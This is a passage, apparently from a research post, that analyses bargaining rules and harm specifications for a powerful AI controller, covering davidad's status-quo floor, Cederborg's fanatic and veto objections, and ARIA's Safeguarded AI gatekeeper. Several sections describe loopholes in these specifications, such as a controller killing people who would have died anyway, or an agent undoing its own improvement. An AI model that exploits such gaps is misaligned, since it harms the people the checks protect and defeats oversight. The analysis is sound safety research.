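Policy D is now worth the same to citizen 1 as the lottery, so citizen 1's surplus from D is zero, and so is the product of the three surpluses. The solution therefore has to give citizen 1 more than D does, and the best way is to mix D with a small probability p of E. The surpluses become 6p, 10/3 − 9p and 1 − 2p, and their product is largest when p is about 0.14. The expected utilities are then about (4.8, 2.7, 3.7). Compared with D, citizen 1 gains 0.8, citizen 2 loses 1.3 and citizen 3 loses 0.3. There is also a 14% chance that the controller carries out E.

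It may seem that the floor helps simply by taking E off the menu. To check this, we can bar E from the dictators' choices and from the final policy separately:

| Can a dictator choose E? | Can the final policy include E? | Nash's choice | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | D | (4, 4, 4) |
| No | Yes | D | (4, 4, 4) |
| Yes | No | 85% D, 15% A | (4.3, 3.5, 3.5) |
| Yes | Yes | 86% D, 14% E | (4.8, 2.7, 3.7) |

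If no dictator can choose E, the solver does not use it even when it is available. If a dictator can choose E, citizen 1 gains even though the final policy cannot contain it, because the others concede a share of A. A floor on the final policy alone would therefore not be enough, and davidad's clarification correctly restricts what a dictator can choose.

As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt put it, a party that stands to gain little from agreement has a stronger position in bargaining. Citizen 1 gains little because the lottery already includes a one-in-three chance of E. In a real negotiation, citizen 1 would have to convince the others that the threat of E was serious, but the formula treats it as certain to be carried out whenever citizen 1 is drawn. Citizen 1 therefore gains bargaining power just from having a wish to impose harm included in their preference model.

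Citizen 1 would get about as much from a strong but harmless wish. If E were worth (10, 1, 2), it would pass the floor, and the solution would be worth about (4.9, 3.5, 3.7). The floor removes only advantages that depend on pushing somebody below the status quo. Without the floor, citizen 2 can also do much worse than in the original example. If E lowered citizen 2's utility by fifty units instead of five, the solution would be worth about (4.8, −3.2, 3.7), and citizen 2 would be better off with no AI.

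With the floor, the citizens could also reach D by themselves, using a voting method that Heitzig and Simmons (2010) propose in *Some chance for consensus*. Each voter submits a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins, and otherwise a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. Heitzig and Simmons show that if everyone prefers some option to this lottery, naming it on every consensus ballot is a stable result. D meets this condition with the floor, since it gives each citizen 4 instead of the lottery's 8/3. Without the floor, citizen 1 expects 4 from either D or the lottery and has no reason to endorse D.

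A looser floor, applied only to expected utility, would allow E again. As dictator, citizen 1 could ask for a lottery with a 4/9 chance of E and a 5/9 chance of D, which leaves citizen 2 with an expected utility of exactly 0 and gives citizen 1 about 6.7, more than A does. The disagreement point would be about (2.9, 2.3, 3.4). Nash's rule still picks D, but the threat has shifted the disagreement point in citizen 1's favour. Davidad does not specify in his reply which kind of floor he means.

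### Honesty, ties and modest policies

Davidad wants stakeholders to be able to work together without hiding their goals. Random dictatorship rewards honesty when it makes the decision, but not when it only sets the disagreement point for Nash bargaining. Suppose citizen 1 reports that D is worth only 2. Citizen 1's favourite permitted policy is still A, so the disagreement point stays at 8/3 each, but D now appears to leave citizen 1 worse off than the lottery. To compensate, the solver chooses A with probability 0.26 and D with probability 0.74. Citizen 1's true expected value rises from 4 to about 4.5, while the other two citizens drop to 3.2. Anyone who writes their own preference model therefore has a reason to understate how much they like the compromise.

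Ties are a smaller problem. If a dictator likes two policies equally, the lottery does not determine which one to count, and the choice may matter a lot to everyone else. *Random serial dictatorship* goes through people in a random order, letting each next person choose among the options still tied. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four people and four options in which this method puts some probability on two options, although everyone would do better with an even chance of the other two. They prove that with at least four people and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ties can treat people and options evenly, avoid this kind of waste and prevent people from gaining by lying. Davidad's solver could remove the waste in its bargaining step, but the tie-breaking rule would still affect how the gains are divided.

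The bigger difficulty with relying on the floor to restrain the controller is that the disagreement point comes from maximizing, since each dictator picks their best permitted policy. A modest policy worth (2, 2, 2) would leave everyone well above the status-quo floor, but it falls short of the lottery's 8/3, so the solver could not choose it even if the only alternatives were A, B and C.

More powerful technology makes this worse. Suppose the controller becomes able to give any one citizen 30 while leaving the other two at exactly 0. The floor permits this, and the lottery is now worth 10 to each citizen. D no longer qualifies, and no other available policy beats the lottery, so the lottery is actually held and one citizen gets 30 while the others get 0. Measuring gains from the status quo would give the same result here, since the Nash product is also higher for an equal chance at 30 than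 for a certain 4. The solver therefore selects more extreme policies even though the floor has not changed.

Item 5 of *A list of core AI safety problems* has separate ways to limit ambition, so item 13 does not have to do it alone. These include a cap on the probability of success that the controller gets credit for, for example at 98%, and a penalty for diverging from the course the world would take if no powerful AI acted.

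## Stakeholders who want others to be worse off

A status-quo floor stops stakeholders from gaining by threatening to push others below it. It works less well when stakeholders have strong views about each other's lives, because a policy that helps one person is then a loss to anyone who wanted that person to suffer.

Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, pressed this point on davidad in the comments under *A list of core AI safety problems*. Cederborg first objected in April 2024 that a few fanatics could dominate the bargain if the random dictator could choose anything. Cederborg had already worked out this argument against another proposal that starts from the same lottery.

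### A parliament with fanatics in it

That proposal is a version of *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends this only for an extremely advanced AI that its builders are extremely confident they can align.

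A 2016 account of the idea deals with the remaining disagreements through a parliament in which a delegate for each person negotiates and votes. Nick Bostrom had suggested a similar parliament in 2009 for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The delegates must act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that every ballot might decide the outcome. No lottery takes place, but the assumption forces majorities to bargain with minorities.

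In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) supposes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, and that a few people are fanatics who regard everyone else as a heretic. The fanatics most want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can. Their delegates will vote for this maximum punishment unless they get a better offer, and the other delegates have to treat each such vote as creating a real chance that it will happen. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates will therefore vote for the lesser punishment if they think a small chance of the maximum is worse.

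The lesser punishment can itself be almost unlimited, provided the AI can devise a far worse one. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. An AI working exactly as its designers intended could therefore produce an outcome much worse than extinction. In another of Cederborg's versions, heretics who are willing to convert can escape punishment by voting to have the others tortured.

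Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023 to the page on extrapolated volition. A reader quotes the note under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, picking a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would therefore do slightly better by handing over the entire future in exchange for being left alone. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator.

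A later commenter doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and minds designed for happiness might not be able to suffer more intensely than they enjoy things. The arithmetic partly supports this. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the same lottery would be worth 0.98, and the 1% could extract very little. If only one person in a million wanted the hell, the lottery would be worth about 0.9999 even with hell 100 times as bad.

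So the argument works only if the possible harm grows faster than the number of fanatics shrinks. Cederborg accepts that the fanatics could not obtain the lesser punishment if people's utilities for it were already close to those for the worst possible outcome, but expects a clever AI to find something far worse. That fear seems reasonable, and a designer gains little by assuming otherwise. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), Cederborg makes the general point that people who want to inflict serious harm get a bigger advantage than people who want to inflict less.

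Removing the imagined lottery from the parliament creates a different problem. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a united 51% could then do whatever it liked to the other 49%, even if it barely cared about the result. In ordinary politics, fear of a civil war would restrain such a majority, but a sufficiently powerful AI on its side would remove that fear.

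### When every improvement offends someone

Davidad restricts the dictator to Pareto improvements, which deals with the first objection because hurting heretics would put them below the floor. Cederborg agreed that this was an important difference but argued that the floor might also rule out everything else.

Some people believe that anyone with the power to punish heretics has a duty to do it. To them, a world with a powerful AI that lets heretics go unpunished is worse than a world without one. Cederborg imagines two such people, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who the heretics are. Everyone alive is a heretic to at least one of them, so nobody's life can get better without making things worse for Gregg or Jeff.

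In the invented table below, Gregg regards Jeff and Ann as heretics, and Jeff regards Gregg as one. The controller can supply clean water, which is davidad's example of a bounded task. The water makes each person better off by 3, but tolerating an AI that spares heretics makes Gregg and Jeff each worse off by 11.

| Policy | Gregg | Jeff | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water for everyone, no punishment | −8 | −8 | 3 |
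| The same, plus the largest possible payments to Gregg and Jeff | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| Punishment for Jeff and Ann, water for Gregg | 5 | −50 | −50 |
| Punishment for Gregg, water for Jeff and Ann | −50 | 5 | 3 |

Every policy that involves an AI leaves somebody below 0. A lottery over the policies doesn't help, because Gregg's and Jeff's utilities add up to a negative number in each of those rows, and therefore in any average of them. A random dictator can therefore choose only the world without AI, and there are no gains for Nash's rule to divide.

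The exchange with davidad ends with this objection. In the 2025 post, Cederborg goes further and calls the restricted proposal incoherent, arguing that whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, someone in a large population will end up worse off. "Incoherent" seems too strong, since "don't build it" is a definite answer. But a bargaining rule that always gives this answer is of no use to people who want to build an AI.

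A designer could get a non-empty set of improvements by giving fewer people a status-quo floor. Cederborg illustrates the danger of this with a second pair of characters, Bob and Dave. Bob wants heretics to suffer and considers half of all people heretics. Dave is an altruist who wants people to have good lives on average. If only Bob and Dave are stakeholders, the improvements they can agree on make non-heretics much better off and heretics much worse off.

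Suppose everyone has a well-being of 10 without the AI, and the controller can raise every non-heretic to 100. Bob's utility rises by one for each unit of well-being the heretics lose, and Dave's utility is the population's average well-being. Dave will accept any policy that keeps the average at 10 or above, so the heretics can fall to −80. Nash's rule puts them at −35, whether gains are measured from the status quo or from a lottery between Bob's and Dave's favourite permitted policies. If everyone's well-being without the AI were only 2, the heretics could fall to −96, and Nash's rule would put them at −47.

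The heretics in this example have no floor. If each had one, they would veto every policy that Bob likes. The boundary protections among davidad's safety features should also rule out torture before Bob and Dave start negotiating. These protections do not resolve the deadlock between Gregg and Jeff, because both object to the clean water too.

### How strong the objection has to be

Cederborg says the deadlock holds only if nobody can persuade Gregg or Jeff to tolerate the AI, even by offering them more influence over the far future. Their objection can be finite, as long as it outweighs the most that the controller can offer. In the table, the largest possible payments are worth 6 to each man, and payments worth 9 would turn the third row into (1, 1, 3), which passes the floor. A powerful controller can offer a lot, but most people's utility from extra wealth eventually levels off, whereas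 a moral objection may not shrink at all.

A lottery can also restore a bargain if the punishment is mild. Suppose the punishment lowers its victims' utility to −3 instead of −50. A fair coin toss between the last two rows then gives Gregg and Jeff an expected utility of 1 each, and Ann exactly 0. The lottery meets a floor on expected utility, although the controller is certain to punish somebody. A floor on every outcome would rule out the lottery and leave the deadlock in place.

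A commenter on the 2025 post doubted that spite would usually cause a deadlock, since fanatics and heretics already trade. In the commenter's example, one fanatic and nine heretics have a button that can produce up to twenty cakes and another that produces torture. Each heretic wants cake and no torture. The fanatic gains one unit for each cake they get and for each unit of torture a heretic suffers, and loses one unit for each cake a heretic gets. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone is better off.

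The commenter called this division unfair, but Nash's rule selects the same one, whether bargaining starts from the status quo or from davidad's restricted lottery. The solution includes no torture, because giving a heretic cake and then enough torture to cancel the benefit would waste the cake. If the fanatic cared only about their own cake, everyone would get two cakes. If the fanatic disliked a heretic's cake nine times as much as they liked their own, the fanatic would get 18.2 cakes and each heretic 0.2.

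In this example, the floor protects the heretics from torture but lets the fanatic demand concessions for accepting their good fortune, with larger concessions for a stronger dislike. A selfish stakeholder could get the same concessions by writing a dislike they don't feel into a preference model.

Cederborg answered that no compensation can resolve some objections. Bob may see an AI that fails to punish heretics as unethical whatever good it does later, just as a murderer who gives to charity is still a murderer. Bob may also care more about keeping unethical agents out of power than about his own comfort. The commenter came to accept that this defeats any proposal that uses a world with no superintelligence as its baseline, because Bob would object even to an AI that did nothing.

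The commenter then suggested measuring improvements from a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that its existence could no longer count as a loss. Cederborg replied with another character, who doesn't think of an idle AI as an agent and objects only once it acts. The commenter found this second character less convincing, and it does seem easier to imagine someone who opposes creating a powerful AI than someone who objects only when it acts.

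It is hard to know how many people have preferences this rigid. The commenter cited figures in which more than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Agreeing with such a statement has no consequences, and many of those people would presumably accept a good offer. Some might also change their minds after the reflection that extrapolated volition requires. The rarity of fanatics was a fair reply to the first objection, but it helps much less here, because a veto doesn't depend on numbers and two people in eight billion could be enough.

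The result also depends on how designers build the preference models. The deadlock disappears if they cap the utility that a person can lose from other people's good fortune at less than the controller can give them in compensation. But designers who do this are deciding in advance that no moral objection of this kind can be absolute, which Gregg and Jeff would think misrepresents their views.

### If the bargain fails

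A failed bargain may not preserve the world without superintelligence that the floor refers to, because refusing to build one AI does not stop somebody else from building another. Item 11 of davidad's list covers this risk separately, with global limits on computing power and the monitoring needed to enforce them. If those measures fail, a deadlock caused by the floor can leave everyone below it.

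In the table, Gregg puts a tolerant AI that supplies water at −8. Suppose he puts being killed by somebody else's unsafe AI at −100, and deadlock makes that outcome 30% likely. Deadlock is then worth −30 to him, so he would do better to accept the water. The floor still blocks the policy because −8 is below 0. Using the realistic alternative as the reference would restore the bargain but lower the floor for everyone. Even this wouldn't satisfy an objector like Cederborg's Bob, who would rather see the world burn than see the wrong side win.

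A veto also protects a bad status quo as firmly as a good one. Cederborg imagines a reference world in which an AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. If Gregg and Jeff are rigid enough, they would still veto any relief, because everyone it helped would be a heretic to one of them.

The people in charge may also refuse to wait. In a discussion under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg supposes that the United Nations Security Council controls a limited AI that has shut down all competing projects. Its members have agreed on a more powerful successor but would like more time to check the design. If a new political movement took over one of the five countries with a veto, the others could no longer launch the successor, possibly for good. The current members therefore have a reason to launch it early, before anyone has found its flaws.

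Powerful stakeholders could also ignore the formula. A commenter on the 2023 post observed that governments with significant militaries will compare any deal with what they could get by acting without one. If Gregg and Jeff block an agreement that every major government wants, the governments will probably drop them from the list of stakeholders. Once designers accept that some people can lose their veto this way, they need a principle for deciding who can. Otherwise, the heretics in Bob and Dave's bargain may be the next to lose theirs.

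### Which preferences should count

One such principle would keep everyone in the bargain but exclude some of their preferences. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1970s that a moral calculation should leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. Excluding these preferences gives everyone two cakes in the cake example. In the Gregg and Jeff example, it leaves the water worth 3 to each person, so the second row passes the floor.

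A broader version would leave out all preferences about other people's lives, including kind ones. Dave the altruist would then have almost nothing to bargain for, and a mother's preference model would not include what happens to her children. The narrower version avoids this, but somebody has to separate hostile preferences from the rest.

The commenter on the 2025 post proposed something close to the narrower version, in which people could still prefer that a neighbour stop cracking his knuckles, but not that he suffer. Cederborg replied that a fanatic can ask for cruel treatment without mentioning suffering. One character, George, wants heretics put in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret. A filter for wishes to hurt people might miss this.

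Preferences can also cause a deadlock without any hostility. In Cederborg's example, Intef and Ahmose follow ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, and both temples are now in ruins. Intef believes that anyone able to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Both temples need the same stones, and each man regards an AI that makes the wrong choice as unfit to decide the world's future. Almost nobody else would mind either choice. If neither man will accept a payment, the floor rules out rebuilding either temple, and leaving the stones alone offends both men.

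Ignoring preferences about other people can also leave everyone with an outcome they all like less than another available one, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970 with his *liberal paradox*. A prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

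If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the libertine reads it and the prude doesn't, though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, respect Pareto optimality and give at least two people the final say over even one personal matter each. A bargaining solver that ignores nosy preferences can therefore choose an outcome that is Pareto-optimal under the edited preferences but not under the actual ones, and stakeholders may notice that they would all have preferred a different outcome.

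Protected boundaries restrict what the controller may do to people instead of what people may want. They would remove the last two rows of the table and protect the heretics whom Bob and Dave left out. But Gregg and Jeff would still veto the water unless the designers also counted only a breach of a person's own boundary as a loss to that person. That rule would remove most of the veto, along with most of what the floor measures. For example, a man who loses his job to the controller's new factory might be much worse off even though nothing has crossed his boundary.

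Critch has suggested that people might be treated as having agreed to boundaries *acausally*, meaning without communicating, because each can work out what the others would accept. Cederborg replied that no such agreement is possible in a group that includes Gregg and Jeff. If so, the designers would have to impose the boundaries, which is defensible, but they couldn't claim that everyone had consented.

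Cederborg proposes giving each person influence over which preferences *about them* the AI adopts. The modified parliament in the 2023 post would count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone with punishment, so other people's delegates would have no reason to make concessions to them. Cederborg thinks every AI that takes its goals from a large population needs this feature, though it would not be enough to make one safe.

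The rule works well for direct wishes to punish people, but harder cases depend on its wording. Gregg's objection to a tolerant AI is a preference about both the AI and Jeff and Ann. If it counts as being about Jeff and Ann, they can have it ignored and the water passes the floor, but if it counts as being only about the AI, the deadlock remains. Intef's and Ahmose's demands concern only stones and the AI that handles them, so it isn't obvious how the rule could exclude either demand.

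The exception for well-being is also open to abuse, since many persecutors have sincerely believed that punishment would save the victim's soul. And some preferences about other people deserve to count without those people's approval. For example, a farmer may want a factory owner upstream to stop poisoning the river, but the owner is unlikely to approve. A workable rule would have to distinguish interfering in the owner's life from protecting others against what he does, which again raises the problem of where one person's boundary ends.

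Cederborg accepts that there will be many borderline cases, but argues that the remedy changes what kind of AI people would be building. Suppose everyone except one man wants him to become the sort of person who doesn't crack his knuckles, and nobody cares about anything else at stake. An AI that carries out the will of the group would change him, while one that gives him a real say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. The two requirements conflict even in this trivial case, so designers who adopt Cederborg's remedy can no longer claim that their AI does what humanity as a whole wants.

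## Safeguarded AI: comparing each person's fate with doing nothing

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by davidad. Its goal was to develop safe controllers for electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, which was more modest than his 2022 design for a system that builds infrastructure across the planet.

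He published the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, under his full name (Dalrymple, 2024). In it, he argues that ordinary safety tests can't give enough assurance for such controllers, because evaluators ask a model a finite number of questions and expert attackers can't try everything. He proposes a *gatekeeper*, a set of AI tools that keeps the world modelling and safety proofs of the 2022 design and lets a controller run only if its proof is valid. His example of a specification compares what happens to each person under the AI with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

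### The specification, term by term

In lightly simplified notation, the specification is

E over ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, World(AI, ω)) and not Harmed(v, World(Nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴.

- **ω** is one complete way of settling everything that the world model leaves uncertain, such as the weather and equipment failures.
- **World(AI, ω)** is the course of events that the model predicts if the controller runs and the unknowns turn out as in ω. **World(Nothing, ω)** has the same unknowns, but the controller does nothing.
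- **Harmed(v, …)** is true if person v comes to harm in that course of events. Somebody has to define what counts as harm.
- **∃v** means "for at least one person v".
- **E** averages over all the ways the unknowns could turn out. The statement in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so its average is a probability.

The probability that somebody comes to harm who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing must therefore stay below 1 in 10,000.

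Using the same ω in both worlds can determine whether the controller stays within the limit. Suppose a patient has a 2% risk of harm without the controller and a 1% risk with it. If the remaining 1% falls in heatwaves that would have harmed the patient anyway, the controller has caused no new harm. If it falls in mild weather, when the patient would otherwise have been fine, the controller has caused the whole 1%, which is a hundred times the limit. Statistics on how often patients come to harm can't distinguish these cases, so the world model has to represent causes. Dalrymple accordingly lists counterfactual queries among the things a specification language would need to add.

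The limit applies to the chance that anyone in the population is harmed. If the controller adds an independent one-in-a-million risk for each of 1,000 people, the chance of harming at least one of them is about 1 in 1,000, or ten times the limit. The limit doesn't depend on how many people are harmed, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing a million people is within it, although that amounts to 50 expected deaths.

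The limit also has to cover the whole deployment. A controller that makes 10,000 decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody, has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

A yes-or-no definition of harm also misses differences of degree. If someone would have broken an arm without the AI but dies with it, they come to harm in both cases, so the death doesn't count. Separate limits for injury and death would fix this case. In a later text of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple refers to work by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern on measuring harm by degree. He also mentions a decision rule based on regret, meaning how far an action falls short of the best one available. Regret would count missed opportunities, which the probability limit ignores.

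### A limit on harm is not a floor on utility

The limit on harm requires much less information than a floor on utility, because nobody has to give every policy a utility number, though reviewers do have to agree on what counts as harm. The limit can also protect everyone in the world model, including the heretics whom Bob and Dave left out of their bargain. Gregg and Jeff could no longer veto clean water, since a heretic's good fortune doesn't harm them in any ordinary sense. The designers would still overrule the two men's moral views, but openly, in the definition of harm.

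The limit gives up any accounting of gains and losses. In the invented cases below, harm means injury or the loss of a home.

| What the controller does to a resident | Limit on harm | Floor on expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Takes her house and pays her more than it is worth to her | Fails | Passes |
| Puts her out of work and pays her nothing | Passes | Fails |
| Adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, with a rise in income that she thinks is worth it | Fails | Passes |
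| Prevents a free clinic from opening that she would have used | Passes | Fails |

Designers could widen the definition of harm to include losing a job or a clinic. But the more the definition includes, the closer it comes to "worse off, all things considered", and designers would then need preference models again.

The limit can also reject a policy that reduces everyone's risk. Suppose ten people a year die on a city's roads on average, and a controller that retimes the traffic lights would halve every resident's risk, cutting deaths to five. The new timings put different cars at different junctions, so most of those five people would have lived under the old timings. If all of them would have, the chance of at least one such death in a year is over 99%. A floor on expected utility would allow the controller, because every resident is safer.

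This problem gets worse over time. Over several decades, almost any large intervention changes who meets whom and which children are born. Someone who exists only because the AI acted wouldn't exist if it had done nothing, so they couldn't be harmed in that case. Taken literally, the comparison therefore counts any injury to them against the controller.

The specification therefore best suits short periods and contained systems, and Dalrymple seems to have planned for this. His criteria for early applications exclude systems that are too sensitive to their starting conditions. The later text calls for guarantees over a finite period, with a particular focus on harm from within the controlled system. A limit of this kind would be hard to use for the task he described in 2022, which could take decades.

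### What "doing nothing" could mean

"Status quo" can mean today's conditions held fixed, the future with this AI inactive, or the future with no powerful AI anywhere. Dalrymple's specification uses the second, replacing this AI with an idle controller and leaving the rest of the world model unchanged, including any AI systems that other people run. In his August 2023 exchange with Cederborg, he had measured improvements against a world without superintelligence. These two baselines are nearly the same unless somebody else has a powerful AI, in which case they differ greatly.

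Suppose a fishing town catches 100 tonnes a year. Fish stocks are recovering, so the catch would reach 130 tonnes in a world with no powerful AI. But other companies run AI-controlled fleets, which will cut the town's catch to 40 tonnes if this controller stays idle. The controller can choose among three policies, which would give the town 50, 110 or 140 tonnes. For simplicity, the town cares only about its catch.

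| Baseline | Floor (tonnes) | Policies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Today's conditions held fixed | 100 | 110, 140 |
| This AI inactive, other fleets running | 40 | 50, 110, 140 |
| No powerful AI anywhere | 130 | 140 |

Each policy is compared with what would happen if this AI were inactive. A policy that halves the present catch therefore counts as an improvement if the catch would otherwise fall even further, while one that adds a tenth is rejected if the catch would otherwise rise by more.

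Staying idle always satisfies a floor set at this AI's own inactivity, but it may not satisfy other floors. If the controller could not restrain the other fleets at all, there might be no policy that reaches 100 tonnes, let alone 130. Every policy, including doing nothing, would then violate the floor.

"Doing nothing" also needs a careful definition. Suppose a controller has replaced the human operators of an electricity grid. If doing nothing means that neither the controller nor anyone else sends commands, the baseline may be a blackout, and almost any policy looks harmless by comparison. A fairer baseline assumes the operators are still running the grid. Dalrymple's preferred applications would make this possible, because he wants each to have an existing way of running the system for comparison.

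### Bleak baselines and forecasting errors

A bad baseline weakens a floor on expected utility more than it weakens the limit on harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone else's AI kills everyone if the controller does nothing. If survival is worth 100 to each person and death 0, the floor is 70. A policy that stops the other AI but has a 25% chance of killing everyone is worth 75, so it meets the floor. But it badly fails the limit on harm, because there is a 17.5% chance (25% of 70%) that it kills people who would have lived if the controller had done nothing.

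The limit on harm has a gap in the other 30% of cases. Everyone would have died anyway, so nothing the controller does to them counts as new harm. The controller could stop the other AI and then kill people for its own purposes without adding to the total.

Forecasting errors affect every baseline except today's conditions. If the town would catch 100 tonnes without the AI but the forecast is 130, the floor rules out a policy that would yield 120 tonnes, which the town would have welcomed. If the forecast is 80, the floor allows a policy that would yield 90 and leave the town worse off. Nobody can check the forecast once the controller acts, because the world in which it did nothing never happens. People who want a particular policy also have a reason to argue for a low forecast. Dalrymple's requirement that teams of people audit the world models is some protection against this, though auditors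 can also disagree about the future.

If the world model contains several theories with no agreed probabilities, the policy has to be compared with inaction inside each theory. Suppose that if stocks are healthy, the town would catch 100 tonnes without the AI and 90 under some policy, while if stocks are depleted, it would catch 60 without the AI and 70 under the policy. Comparing the worst cases gives 70 under the policy against 60 without the AI, so the policy seems to pass. But the policy leaves the town worse off if stocks are healthy, and only the comparison inside each theory shows this.

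### After the controller has acted

Researchers have debated the same choice of baseline in work on side effects, which they usually try to prevent by penalizing an agent for changing the world too much. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several baselines. An agent that measures change from the starting state may interfere with events unrelated to its task. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the person from eating it.

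Measuring change from a world in which the agent never acted avoids this but creates a different problem. In another example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can then cancel its change by putting the vase back on the belt.

A floor doesn't penalize improvements, so it gives the controller no reason to undo them, but it can still fail to protect them. Suppose a patient would have died in March if the AI had done nothing. The controller saves the patient in March, then diverts electricity from the hospital in June, and the patient dies. If the specification covers the whole year, the patient dies within that period either way, so the June death doesn't violate the floor.

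Krakovna and colleagues favoured comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This would count the June death, because the patient was alive and well when the controller diverted the electricity. But it creates a different loophole if people come to depend on the AI. Life without the AI might be worth 100 to a town's residents in the first year, but only 30 in the tenth, once the people who used to run the town's services have retired. If the floor is set at the current value of switching the AI off, the controller could then bring the residents down to 30. Designers could require a policy to pass both comparisons, but that would make the floor stricter.

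### Boundaries instead of a forecast

Critch's boundaries offer a different reference point. Designers would ask how well each person would do if nobody crossed anyone else's boundary, instead of predicting what people would do to each other without the AI. The difference matters most when the status quo already includes harm.

Suppose a factory pollutes a farm downstream. Under the status quo, the factory owner's utility is 10 and the farmer's is 2. If the owner had to keep the waste off the farm, he would cut production, and their utilities would be 4 and 8. A controller can redesign the process so that the two have 16 units to share, and payments between them transfer utility one for one.

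| Disagreement point | Factory | Farmer | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 2 | Factory 12, farmer 4 |
| Boundaries respected | 4 | 8 | Factory 6, farmer 10 |

Measuring gains from the status quo rewards the factory for giving up something it arguably had no right to do. Starting from boundaries removes this reward. The designers also no longer have to forecast how much the factory would have polluted, though they still have to forecast how each side would manage without the pollution.

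Under the boundary version, the factory ends up with 6, which is 4 less than it has now, so a status-quo floor would rule this out. Keeping the factory at 10 and the farmer at 8 would take 18 units, and there are only 16. There may therefore be no policy that satisfies both a status-quo floor and a boundary-based disagreement point.

The factory may also dispute where the farmer's boundary lies, particularly if it was there before the farm.

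### What became of bargaining in the programme

The 2024 thesis gives bargaining a small role. Dalrymple worried that a method for making AI systems meet any specification could be dangerous if the people affected had no say in the specification. He therefore included a "sociotechnical gate", a set of procedures for stakeholders to discuss acceptable risks and decide whether to approve each deployment. Researchers on this part of the programme would also suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" to help train controllers with several objectives.

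The gate was supposed to ensure that benefits exceed risks in expectation. This condition applies to the total and sets no floor for each person. The later text omits the phrase about benefits and risks, and moves the work into the part of the programme that builds shared tools.

In *ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, a mailing list post from 31 January 2024, Heitzig (2024) wrote that the programme's thesis named social choice theory as one of its methods and that davidad had expressed an interest in working with the social choice community.

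Later that year, in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Bargaining was one of five example topics, alongside public deliberation, tools for governing the systems, rules for the organizations that develop them, and fair distribution of the benefits. Applicants could study how to handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals, preferences and tolerance for risk.

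ARIA suggested two approaches. One was to combine different people's specifications, each listing states to reach and states to avoid, into a single score for a course of events. The other was to use reinforcement learning to explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find the one a bargaining rule would select. The example papers for the second approach include work by Dima and colleagues on agents that meet several targets without maximizing anything. ARIA's description of the topic doesn't require a floor, a disagreement point or Nash's rule.

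ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six teams it chose. Their topics include AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, private verification, and deliberation about specifications. The project closest to bargaining is *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*, led by Markus Brill, then at the University of Warwick. Its team includes Heitzig, who co-wrote both the consensus voting method and the paper on agents that don't maximize.

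ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the programme's machine learning, including methods for training controllers that could pass the gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* projects page now lists that part as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot".

Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, explained the decision in a second thesis in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved the £18 million to software tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

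After these changes, Ammann still gives a limit on the probability of harm, relative to doing nothing, as an example of a specification. She also remains interested in bargaining solutions, including ones that work when designers only partly know people's preferences and attitudes to risk.

But bargaining has lost much of its purpose within the programme. ARIA cancelled the project that would have trained controllers with several objectives, and it is less obvious why stakeholders would bargain over verified software than over the future of the planet. Without an agreement on gatekeepers, a failed bargain is also less likely to leave them in a world with no powerful AI.

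### What the funded researchers have published

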